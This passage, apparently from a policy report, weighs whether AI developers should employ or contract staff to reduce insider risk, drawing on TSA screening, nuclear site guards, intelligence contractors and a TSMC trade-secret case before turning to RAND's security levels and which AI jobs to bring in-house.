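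Making either group employees can lose its benefit if they also gain wider access. Suppose the labellers become employees with ordinary internal accounts, and each can do $100 million of harm instead of $20 million. Even if the chance of harm falls by half, the expected loss rises from $8 million to $20 million a year. Limiting access reduces the savings from conversion. If no administrator could do more than $50 million of damage alone, converting the ten of them would save $0.5 million and cost $0.6 million.

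The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Stolen model weights could harm many people who have no connection with the developer. If the developer would bear only 2 per cent of a $2 billion loss, converting an administrator from contractor to employee would save it $40,000 a year at a cost of $60,000. The developer would have no financial reason to do so, even though the public would gain far more than the conversion costs.

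## What happened when other security-sensitive organisations brought work in-house

A government can't dismiss harm to the public as easily as a company can. The US government has considered replacing contractors with employees at airports, nuclear weapons sites and intelligence agencies, but it replaced nearly all of them only at airports.

### Airport screeners

Before September 2001, American airlines hired private firms to screen passengers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had criticised their work for years. *Aviation Security*, GAO's testimony from that month, reported that screeners missed 20 per cent of the dangerous objects in government tests in 1987 and did considerably worse as the tests became more realistic. A main cause was staff turnover, which was above 100 per cent a year at most large airports. GAO had reported in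 2000 that turnover exceeded 400 per cent at one airport, and that low wages and few benefits were the main reason.

Most of the other countries GAO visited made airports or the government responsible for screening, and their screeners stayed much longer than American screeners did. According to GAO, one country's screeners found more than twice as many objects as the Americans in a joint test in 1998. But an airport can also hire a contractor, so the foreign evidence doesn't show that screeners need to be public employees.

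In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which hired federal screeners for all but five of the country's commercial airports. Pay, hiring standards, training and procedures changed at the same time, as did the rules on knives, which had allowed passengers to carry blades under four inches. Any improvement after 2001 could therefore have come from these changes rather than from making screeners federal employees.

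The five exceptions make a fairer comparison. Private firms continued to screen passengers at these airports, in a pilot that ranged from San Francisco to Tupelo, Mississippi, and since 2004 other airports have been able to apply to use private screeners. The law requires the firms to meet federal standards for hiring and training, follow the same procedures, and match federal pay and benefits, so the main difference is who employs and manages the screeners.

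The Homeland Security inspector general told Congress in April 2004 that private and federal screeners performed "equally poorly" (The Washington Times, 2004). TSA's head attributed the similar results to identical hiring rules, training and procedures. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) cautioned that TSA's design of the pilot did not allow a proper comparison. A consultant's study for TSA in 2007 found that airports with private screeners did as well as or better than those with federal screeners on four measures, and TSA's own 2008 study found little difference.

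GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared 16 private airports with the averages for airports in the same risk category between 2009 and 2011:

| Measure | What it tests | Result at the private airports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat images | Whether screeners spot a fake weapon that software adds to an X-ray picture | Above average in about half of the comparisons |
| Recertification | How many of the yearly skills tests screeners pass at the first attempt | Above average in most comparisons |
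| Undercover tests | Whether screeners follow procedures when a tester tries to bring in a knife, gun or mock bomb | Not published |
| Checkpoint evaluations | How well screeners instruct passengers and carry out the checks | Below average at most of the six airports tested, in 2011 only |

The government kept the exact scores secret, but GAO described the differences as slight. It also warned against attributing them to the type of employer, because checkpoint layouts, flight schedules and passengers vary by airport. Airports popular with tourists, for example, have more passengers who don't know the rules and bring forbidden items.

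A large advantage for federal employees would probably have shown up in at least one of these studies. The 2001 reform may still have improved screening at every airport by raising pay and standards, and a federal takeover may have been the quickest way to do that. But once the private firms had to meet the same requirements, it seems to have mattered little who employed the screeners. Federal employment didn't guarantee good results either. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past TSA's screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

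The effect on cost is harder to establish. TSA estimated in 2007 that federal screeners would be 17 per cent cheaper than private ones. By 2011 it estimated that airports with private screeners were 3 per cent more expensive, and by 2013 the estimated difference was below 1 per cent. The 2007 figure was partly a mistake, because TSA had left out some of the government's costs.

GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2015) found that TSA's estimates of its own screening costs still left out retirement benefits and other costs borne by the rest of the government, about 9 per cent of the total. At the 13 airports GAO examined, the winning contract prices averaged 11 per cent below TSA's estimates. If federal screening cost $100, TSA would have estimated $91 and the contractor would have charged about $81. Contracting therefore looks up to 19 per cent cheaper, but TSA rejected every bid above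 its estimate, so the comparison includes only airports where a contractor bid at or below it. Contract prices can also rise later, and TSA did not track them against its estimates.

The firms could not save money by paying screeners less than the federal rate, so any real saving must have come from elsewhere. Airport operators told GAO that contractors were better at matching staff to the flight schedule, for instance by splitting a shift between the morning and evening rush. TSA replied that its own managers could do the same.

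Relying on employees also makes an organisation vulnerable when it can't pay them. According to The Spokesman-Review's *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes*, government shutdowns caused TSA staff to miss nearly $1 billion in pay cheques in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, while the private screeners had missed none by April 2026. Some federal screeners resigned or stayed at home, and *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program*, a 2026 research summary, describes delays of up to three hours at some airports.

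In May 2026 TSA offered airports a new scheme, Gold+, under which private firms would run the screening equipment as well as employ the staff. The president of the TSA officers' union objected that contract workers would earn less and that the government would give up direct control of its most sensitive technology, according to NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026). Three airports signed up, but the largest withdrew in August, and TSA said it would build on its older programme instead, according to Federal News Network's *TSA to replace ‘Gold+’ in privatization push* (2026). Twenty airports were using private screeners at the time.

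Screening has more in common with data labelling or help-desk work than with engineering. It is repetitive, managers can test it cheaply, and low pay drives people away. An AI developer could copy the American rules by requiring its vendors to match its own pay, training and checks, but it would lose most of the savings from cheaper labour. The airport studies are much weaker evidence about theft, because they measured whether screeners were attentive and competent, and screeners have no secrets to sell that are comparable to a developer's.

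### Guards at nuclear weapons sites

Private companies employ the armed guards who protect American nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. After 2001 the Department of Energy, which owns the sites, wanted these guards to be able to fight off a determined attack. Few people can do such physically demanding work into their sixties, but the guards' pension terms were worse than those of federal law enforcement officers. The guards could also strike, which is illegal for federal employees, and those at the Pantex plant in Texas did in 2007.

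POGO (2007), a group that campaigns against government waste and misconduct, wrote to the department's head of nuclear security to urge that the guards become federal employees. If they stayed contract staff, POGO wanted the contractors to provide a reasonable retirement plan and the department to prepare properly for strikes.

The Department of Energy decided against federal employment in January 2009. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010), it believed the change would be expensive and produce "little, if any, increase in security effectiveness". The department told a Senate committee that its studies had found it could solve many of the problems while keeping the contractors. Federal employment would also have required complicated legislation on pensions. The department had earlier secured better pensions for the couriers who transport nuclear materials, but they were already federal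 employees.

The Department of Energy chose instead to standardise the guards' equipment and improve their careers. A study group made 29 recommendations on careers and retirement, but GAO found in 2010 that the department had made little progress on them. The department's *Implementation Plan for the 29 Recommendations* (2011) set out how it would proceed. An organisation that rejects conversion because it can fix the problems in other ways still has to make those fixes, and it can easily put them off.

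On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on it and hammered at the wall. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that a critical camera had been broken for about six months. Guards had become used to false alarms, and some who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

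One company supplied Y-12's guards and another maintained the cameras. Federal officials on site told the investigators they had understood they could no longer intervene in the contractors' work. The guard company later lost its contract, and the guards moved to the company that ran the plant, so they were still contractor employees.

Federal guards could also have ignored the alarms, and hiring them would not have repaired a camera that another company maintained. Putting guards and cameras under the same management addressed the failure more directly. Y-12 is a good argument against dividing responsibility for security between companies when nobody in charge feels able to step in. An AI developer can have the same problem if one vendor guards a data centre and another maintains its alarms.

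The fear of strikes is less relevant to AI developers. Employees of private American companies can generally strike too, so a developer that hired its own guards would not gain the protection that the government would have gained. Because the Department of Energy never made the change, nobody has measured how it would have affected security or cost.

### Contractors at intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies hold secrets as valuable as an AI developer's and let contractors see many of them. In 2008 they had about 36,000 contractors working alongside 100,000 government employees, according to the Los Angeles Times. Of the contractors, 27 per cent collected intelligence and ran operations, 19 per cent did analysis, and 22 per cent worked on computer networks and other technology. These figures exclude cafeteria staff, security guards and people who built satellites. Including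 them would raise contractors' share of the workforce from 27 to about 70 per cent.

A contractor cost the agencies about $207,000 a year and a government employee about $125,000, including pensions and other benefits. At those prices, a contractor is cheaper only for work that lasts less than about seven months a year, assuming the agency pays the contractor only for the time worked and the employee for the whole year. Officials defended contractors as a way to fill short assignments. But they admitted that private companies were luring away talented staff with higher pay, so an agency could end up paying much more for people it had trained.

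Defense Secretary Robert Gates tried to reverse the trend in 2009. He planned to replace contractors with up to 30,000 civil servants over five years across the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA). If each replacement had saved the $82,000 difference in the intelligence figures, the plan would have saved almost $2.5 billion a year. But in August 2010, Gates said bringing work in-house had not saved as much as he had hoped. He stopped most replacements in his own office and the defence agencies, and ordered cuts in spending on support contractors instead.

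The Pentagon does much besides intelligence, so its costs may have differed from those of the intelligence agencies. The $82,000 is also a difference between averages, and contractors and employees may have done different jobs. It is unclear how far the intelligence agencies cut back on contractors. A GAO audit in January 2014 found that the civilian agencies' records were too unreliable to show how their use of contractors had changed.

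By then Edward Snowden had disclosed a huge collection of NSA documents. In 2013 he was working at an NSA site in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he had taken the job to gain access to evidence of the NSA's surveillance. He had previously been a CIA employee, but that had not made him loyal to the agencies. It might have mattered, though, that the NSA itself did not decide whether to hire him for his last job.

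The NSA responded mainly by restricting what administrators could do, whoever employed them. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced that two people would have to approve or carry out certain sensitive actions together. He also planned to cut about 90 per cent of the agency's system administrators by automating their work. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the NSA had only partly implemented these and other safeguards, and had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges.

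The government also changed how it vetted people. USIS, a private company, had carried out Snowden's most recent background investigation. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS of passing off hundreds of thousands of unfinished investigations as complete. The company could earn more by doing less work, much as the economics of incomplete contracts would predict. The government dropped USIS that year and later gave most background investigations to a single Defense Department agency, which still uses contractors for much of the fieldwork.

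None of this ended large thefts. Harold Martin, whom the FBI arrested in 2016, had also worked for Booz Allen. Jack Teixeira, who posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine online in 2022 and 2023, was a member of the Air National Guard, not a contractor. Contractors' share of known espionage cases cannot show whether Martin or Teixeira was the more typical offender. But the government did not conclude from its most damaging leak by a contractor that it had to stop using contractors, even to run its networks.

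### Work that may not go outside

US agencies may not contract out "inherently governmental" work, which a 1998 law defines as a function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. White House guidance from 2011 gave agencies two ways to identify such work. Some functions qualify by their nature because they exercise the government's sovereign powers, such as commanding troops or sentencing criminals. Others qualify because of the discretion they involve. A government employee must make any decision that commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless officials have set rules that narrow the choice or will review it.

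A contractor can therefore gather information, analyse it and recommend a decision, as long as an official makes the decision themselves. The guidance told agencies to watch such support closely, because an official who always accepts a contractor's advice has in practice given up the decision. It also named a third category, "critical" functions, which are those an agency needs in order to keep control of its mission. Contractors may do some of this work, but the agency must retain enough capable employees to direct it and to take over if a contractor fails.

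For an AI developer, the equivalent of inherently governmental work might be deciding who may access the model weights, whether a model is safe to release, or how to respond to a suspected theft. A vendor could prepare the evidence, but the developer's own staff would make these decisions.

The "inherently governmental" test has a serious gap as a test for insider risk, because it is based on how much authority a person has and takes little account of what they could steal. The law lists building security and routine maintenance as examples of work that is not normally inherently governmental, yet guards and maintenance workers can reach sensitive places. A system administrator may make no important decisions and still be able to copy everything. Snowden's work, for example, involved very little power to commit the government to anything.

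The test can also restrict people who pose little security risk. An outside adviser who chooses which of two safe models to release would have too much authority under the test, even without access to the weights. A developer that adopted the test would still have to judge separately how much harm each person could do with their access. The category of critical functions is probably more useful, since a developer that outsources its whole help desk may lose the expertise to tell whether the vendor is running it properly.

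### The theft of TSMC's chip secrets

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, depends on suppliers who need to know something about its factories. One is Tokyo Electron, a Japanese manufacturer of chip-making machines. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

Between late 2023 and the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two engineers who still worked at TSMC for confidential information, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026). It concerned the machines that etch TSMC's most advanced chips, the 2-nanometre ones. Prosecutors said that Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its equipment and win more orders from TSMC. Photographs and copies were enough, so nobody had to break into a server.

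TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025. In April 2026 a court convicted four people who worked or had worked at TSMC, along with an employee of the supplier and the supplier itself:

| Defendant | Position | Sentence in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years |
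| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron employee | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million (about $32,000) |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Supplier | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended on conditions |

The subsidiary could avoid the fine by paying two-thirds of the amount to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. The two longest sentences became final on 30 July, when Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the men's appeals, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

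Employing people directly would not have stopped the main leak of information from TSMC, because the engineers who supplied it were already employees. Courthouse News reported that the judge believed Chen had exploited his relationships with former colleagues, whom he knew because TSMC had once employed him too. TSMC also couldn't have avoided using suppliers by hiring a few more engineers, since it would have had to learn to build the machines itself.

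For AI developers, the closest parallel to this case is the leak of an algorithmic insight. Engineers move between developers, their suppliers and their rivals, and can still contact former colleagues. Converting contractors to employees may also give them closer friends inside the company, whom they can still call from their next job.

The supplier's conviction may be the more useful precedent. The case was the first against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. Prosecutors accused the Tokyo Electron subsidiary of failing to supervise Chen and taking too few precautions. Investigators also found other TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence of the 2-nanometre technology reaching third parties. The penalty is small for a company of Tokyo Electron's size, but the risk of a criminal conviction gives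 suppliers a reason to check what new recruits bring from a customer.

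## Controls that apply to everyone, and which jobs to bring in-house

TSMC's engineers could photograph its secrets because their work gave them access to those secrets. Hiring contractors as employees doesn't remove that kind of access. The main alternative is to limit what any one person can see, copy or change, whoever employs them.

### Limiting what one person can do

Compartmentalization divides information and systems so that each person can access only what they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. At a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop. At a more careful company, her manager asks the team that owns the recipe, and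 the team's leader sends a summary of the one point she needs. At the most careful company, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on removable media under a two-person rule.

Compartments limit the loss from every kind of insider, including a careless one. If Dr Chen never learned a secret, she can't let it slip at a playground. But compartments can also slow research, because a question that once took a minute to answer may take days, and researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Some senior people will still need to see several compartments. AI tools can also undo the separation. For example, a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another.

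A developer can also limit how long access lasts. An administrator who needs to repair a server asks for the rights to do so, gets them for perhaps two hours and then loses them automatically. If the administrator needs them for two hours a week, someone who steals their password could use those rights about 1 per cent of the time instead of all of it. This protects well against stolen accounts and people who act on impulse, but less well against a patient thief, who can wait for a genuine repair or invent one. Requests also interrupt managers, who may start approving everything when they are busy, and emergency exceptions can easily become permanent.

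Two-person approval is meant to stop an insider who acts alone. RAND (2024), in an earlier report on protecting model weights, proposes that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve any new copy of the weights. At a higher level of security, changes to the code that controls access to the weights would also have to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could not propose and approve a change overnight.

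The rule also catches honest mistakes and protects people under threat, since there is less point in blackmailing someone who can't act alone. But it slows urgent repairs, and it fails if the reviewer approves without reading or if the software lets people skip the review. Two people can also conspire. If both work for the same vendor, one manager there might be able to pressure both, so at least one should be the developer's own employee.

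Managed devices are computers that the developer supplies and controls. The developer can keep their software up to date and block USB drives, screen captures and unapproved programs, which stops a good deal of careless or opportunistic copying. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with an outdated media program on an employee's home computer. But posting a laptop to someone who will work for three days may cost more than the work is worth. A managed laptop also can't stop its user from photographing the screen, and North Korean workers have operated company laptops from abroad.

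For short projects, a separate environment is usually more practical. The worker logs in to a workspace on the developer's servers that holds the project's tasks and doesn't connect to anything else. Vendors then don't need to keep project material in shared documents, and a dishonest worker can take material from only one project. But the developer has to build the workspace and manage thousands of accounts, and workers lose their usual tools. The isolation can also fail, as it did when vendors' workers gained access to Mythos.

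Monitoring seldom prevents a first theft, but it can cut one short, and it deters people who know about it. Software can learn each person's normal activity and flag departures from it, such as an engineer opening another team's files at night. In a canary trap, the developer gives each team a slightly different version of a document and sees which version leaks. These methods take analysts' time, produce false alarms and may cause resentment. They also tend to miss theft that looks like ordinary work.

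Someone on a two-week project will have left before monitoring software has learned their habits. But when hundreds of people do the same task, the software can compare them with each other, which is harder with engineers whose jobs all differ. Short engagements therefore do not always make monitoring worse.

Closing accounts on the day people leave barely slows work, and it stops angry former workers like the Akhter brothers from using their old access. If accounts expire every week unless the vendor renews them, the developer does not have to wait to hear that a vendor's worker has left. No control can remove what a person remembers, and the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateur attackers could exploit former employees.

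### RAND's five levels

How many of these controls a developer needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing algorithmic insights and set out five levels of protection, each matched to a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative. Most of the measures are technical, so the last column below gives only examples that concern people:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources, roughly | Measures that concern people |
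|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that mention algorithmic insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing only with those who need to know; security training; exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | An insider-threat programme; screening of new hires in relevant roles; spot checks; formal compartments |
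| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; duty rotation and compulsory holidays; travel rules; searches at the exit |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; one compartment per person; possibly housing on site |

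Rotating duties and requiring holidays are old precautions against fraud. Someone who takes over a job for two weeks may notice an odd account or a missing record that the usual person has been hiding.

The first two levels require little more than good ordinary practice, but the top two would change how a company works. Level 5 would especially hinder AI research, because nobody could work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. The framework describes what a developer would probably need to stop a given attacker, but it doesn't recommend a level. Each developer decides whether an insight is worth the effort of protecting it.

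Twenty experts contributed, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well the proposed defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that looked too weak or too strong, and interviewed eight experts at greater length.

The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels, on the need for compartments and on the danger from insiders and spies. They disagreed about physical security: some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most with an intelligence background thought them essential for defending against states. They also disagreed about measures that would make research slower and less collaborative. Hardly anyone denied the drawbacks or the benefits, but they weighed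 them differently. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the people who would have to work under these restrictions had little say.

RAND's 2024 report, which supplied the five-level structure, drew on interviews with 32 experts. They disagreed most about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impossible.

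### Whether the levels depend on employment

None of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose requires a person to be on the developer's payroll. Their exit procedures explicitly cover contractors as well as staff, and their other rules depend on what a person can access. The closest they come to a rule about employment status is a level 5 restriction based on nationality. Only people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, would have access to certain insights, and the developer would not routinely share them with foreign staff. A cleared American contractor could therefore qualify.

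The 2024 report comes closer to a rule about employment. At level 4, RAND says third parties should never have access to the weights or to the protected systems that hold them. That would exclude a vendor's staff, but it is unclear whether an individual contractor counts as a third party. The rule applies only to the weights. Level 3 bars outside services from the weights but mentions no such ban on people.

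RAND also recommends background checks for "all employees" at level 3, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. Vendors would presumably have to screen their people to the same standard, even though the wording literally leaves out contractors, because level 3 also requires any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

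### What developers have promised

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set out how well they will protect their models as the models become more dangerous. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the security standard that Anthropic was about to apply to its strongest model did not have to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Nor did the standard have to stop insiders working for a state. The exception for sophisticated insiders depended on access and applied to employees and contractors alike, so Anthropic promised more protection against a dishonest labeller than against a dishonest engineer who worked with the weights.

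Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels for model weights. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND states that level 2 does not cover insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks remaining at that level. A developer that followed the level 2 recommendation and went no further could therefore still be badly exposed to its own staff.

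OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for restricting access by job and need, and granting it only when required. All three companies revise these documents often, so later versions may contain stronger or weaker commitments.

### Which jobs to bring in-house

A developer using these controls would first limit each job's access to what the work requires. It could then estimate how much harm one person could still do, and ask whether it needs the work all year. Employment makes most sense where one person could still do a lot of harm and the need is constant. The following table applies this to seven jobs. The ratings are rough, and any of them could change depending on a particular company's systems.

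| Job | Harm one person could do | Need for the work | Can access be narrowed? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight administrators | Extreme | Constant | Only partly | Employees |
| Security engineers | Extreme | Constant | Only partly | Employees, with outside specialists for particular tasks |
| Model testers | Moderate to very high | Highest before a release | Usually | A core of employees, plus outsiders |
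| Expert data writers | Low to moderate | In bursts | Yes | Outsourced, in the developer's own environment |
| Reviewers of user conversations | High for the users | Fairly steady | Usually | Either; employees where users remain identifiable |
| Support agents | Moderate to high | Steady, with peaks | Yes | Either; employees for the riskiest requests |
| Guards | Low to high, depending on the doors | Constant | Mostly | Either, under the developer's direct command |

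#### Weight administrators and security engineers

Few people need to copy the weights. For level 3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people be able to copy them and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. About 100 more could run their own programs on the weights through a connection that limits how much data comes out.

In one version of that connection, each researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. Some models' weights take up 1,000 gigabytes or more, so one researcher would need at least 83 years to copy them, and 50 working together would need at least 20 months. However, thieves can compress weights and may not want all of them. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file. At a tenth of the size, one thief would still need more than eight years, but 50 working together would need only two months. The limit therefore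 protects very well against a lone insider but much less well against someone who controls many accounts.

Such limits reduce the danger from researchers but do little about the administrators who run the system and make authorised copies. The developer needs only a few administrators, and needs them all year, so employing them costs little compared with the harm they could do, as the earlier break-even calculation suggested. Even as employees, they should need a second person's approval. An outside technician who comes for a month to install equipment can work beside an employee without getting the same access rights.

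Security engineers can switch off the protections on model weights even if they never handle the weights themselves, and they know what the monitoring misses. RAND suggests hiding most of these details from other staff and, at security level 4, storing the logs on hardware that prevents anyone from editing them. Someone must still decide which alarms to ignore, even with these measures in place.

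RAND accepts that the team on call for emergencies may be internal or external, and a small developer might get better protection from a specialist firm than from two overworked employees. Larger developers have less reason to outsource. At level 3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. A company of 5,000 would therefore have permanent work for 250 security staff.

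#### Model testers and data writers

Two people with the title of model tester may pose very different risks. One might chat with a nearly finished chatbot and note rude answers, while another spends weeks asking a model without safety filters how to attack a power grid. A developer can narrow access by subject, so that someone testing hacking abilities gets a model with the hacking filter off and the biological-weapons filter on. Anthropic's feedback platforms, by contrast, left the biological filters off for about 50,000 people, most of whom presumably didn't need that access.

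A small group of employees can keep testing between releases and remember which weaknesses came back. Outside specialists are still useful for expertise that a developer needs only occasionally, such as knowledge of nerve agents. Specialists who work without filters should complete the same checks as employees with that access before they start, and the developer should record their sessions.

Expert data writers mostly need to see one task and its instructions, so a developer can keep them outsourced and show them little else. Tampering is harder to prevent, because graders must be free to choose the grade. The developer can have three people grade each answer and accept the majority's view. If 1 per cent of graders are dishonest and they act independently, the chance that dishonest graders decide an answer falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, while the cost of grading triples.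 If someone bribes a group of graders, as happened with Coinbase's support agents, they no longer act independently. Assigning tasks at random across several sites would make such bribery harder.

The person who designs the rubrics for a whole subject can bias thousands of answers at once. If the work lasts all year, this person is a better candidate for conversion to employee than any of the writers.

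#### Reviewers, support agents and guards

A developer can narrow the access of people who review user conversations by removing names, addresses and account details, giving each reviewer random extracts, and preventing reviewers from searching for anyone. This works fairly well for text but badly for footage like that from Meta's smart glasses, where a face or a bedroom may identify the person. The developer can blur the footage automatically, collect less of it, or give it to a small team of employees it can supervise closely.

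Support agents need identifiable data, but only about the customer they are helping. The software can restrict agents to the accounts of customers who have asked for help, and can cap how many accounts each agent opens a day. With a cap of 60, ten bribed agents would need 100 working days to copy 60,000 customers' records, and monitoring might catch them in that time. It is therefore reasonable to leave most support with a vendor. Requests to recover a locked account and calls to an IT help desk like Clorox's need more care. A developer might have employees handle these, but each request would still need a check that the employee cannot skip.

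RAND does not ask developers to employ their guards directly. At level 3, either the developer or a high-quality security firm may provide them, but not the building's owner. Anyone walking from a public area to the servers would have to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. At level 4, even two people together would need further approval to reach the servers. These rules would limit the harm a dishonest guard could do in a data centre.

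Offices are harder to protect, because screens and whiteboards are in plain view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments in which hired hackers tried to collect sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. Clearing desks and wiping whiteboards every evening costs much less than employing every guard and cleaner, and it also protects against curious employees. Somebody at the developer should have the authority to give the guards orders, whoever pays them. That authority was missing at the Y-12 nuclear plant.

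### Why auditors and evaluators must stay outside

Some people, such as auditors and independent evaluators, should have deep access without becoming employees. Auditors check a developer's claims about its security, and independent evaluators check its claims about a model's safety. Employees could lose pay and shares by reporting bad news. Even if they reported it anyway, outsiders would trust the report less because they couldn't tell whether the company had softened it. People who built a system also tend to test for failures they have already thought of.

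*AI Security Priorities* ranks protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among its ten most important projects, and standards for the best outside security testers second on its list of cost-effective projects. The rankings came from more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from these recommendations. RAND had already recommended outside reviews from level 2 upwards, but one of its authors also came from Irregular, then called Pattern Labs.

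These outsiders need more access than most employees have, because without it they would test only the system's outer defenses. At level 3, RAND would give an elite outside team the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can find out what a dishonest insider could do. The team could also ask for any other access that would let it test more of the system.

Model evaluators need access to the model well before release, including a version without safety filters, and enough time to study it. They may also need to retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability is absent or only hidden. A developer can allow this without handing over the weights. RAND describes a service in which trusted researchers send in data, receive the model's output and send back corrections, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Evaluators also need permission to question staff and the right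 to publish their results, with the developer allowed to remove genuine secrets but not unwelcome findings.

An evaluator's independence doesn't justify weaker security. Evaluators can go through the same screening as employees with equal access, work on managed devices and lose their accounts when the project ends. Payment is a harder problem, because a developer that pays its evaluator can hire a more lenient one the next year. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel over a bad result would help. Evaluators who take no fee still depend on the developer for access, as METR did at OpenAI.

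The strictest security measures would exclude some useful evaluators. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need the weights themselves, and RAND notes that popular tools for this work give their users full access. At level 3, these researchers could work on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. At level 4, the ban on third parties would exclude them, and the developer would have to make an exception or leave this research to its own employees.
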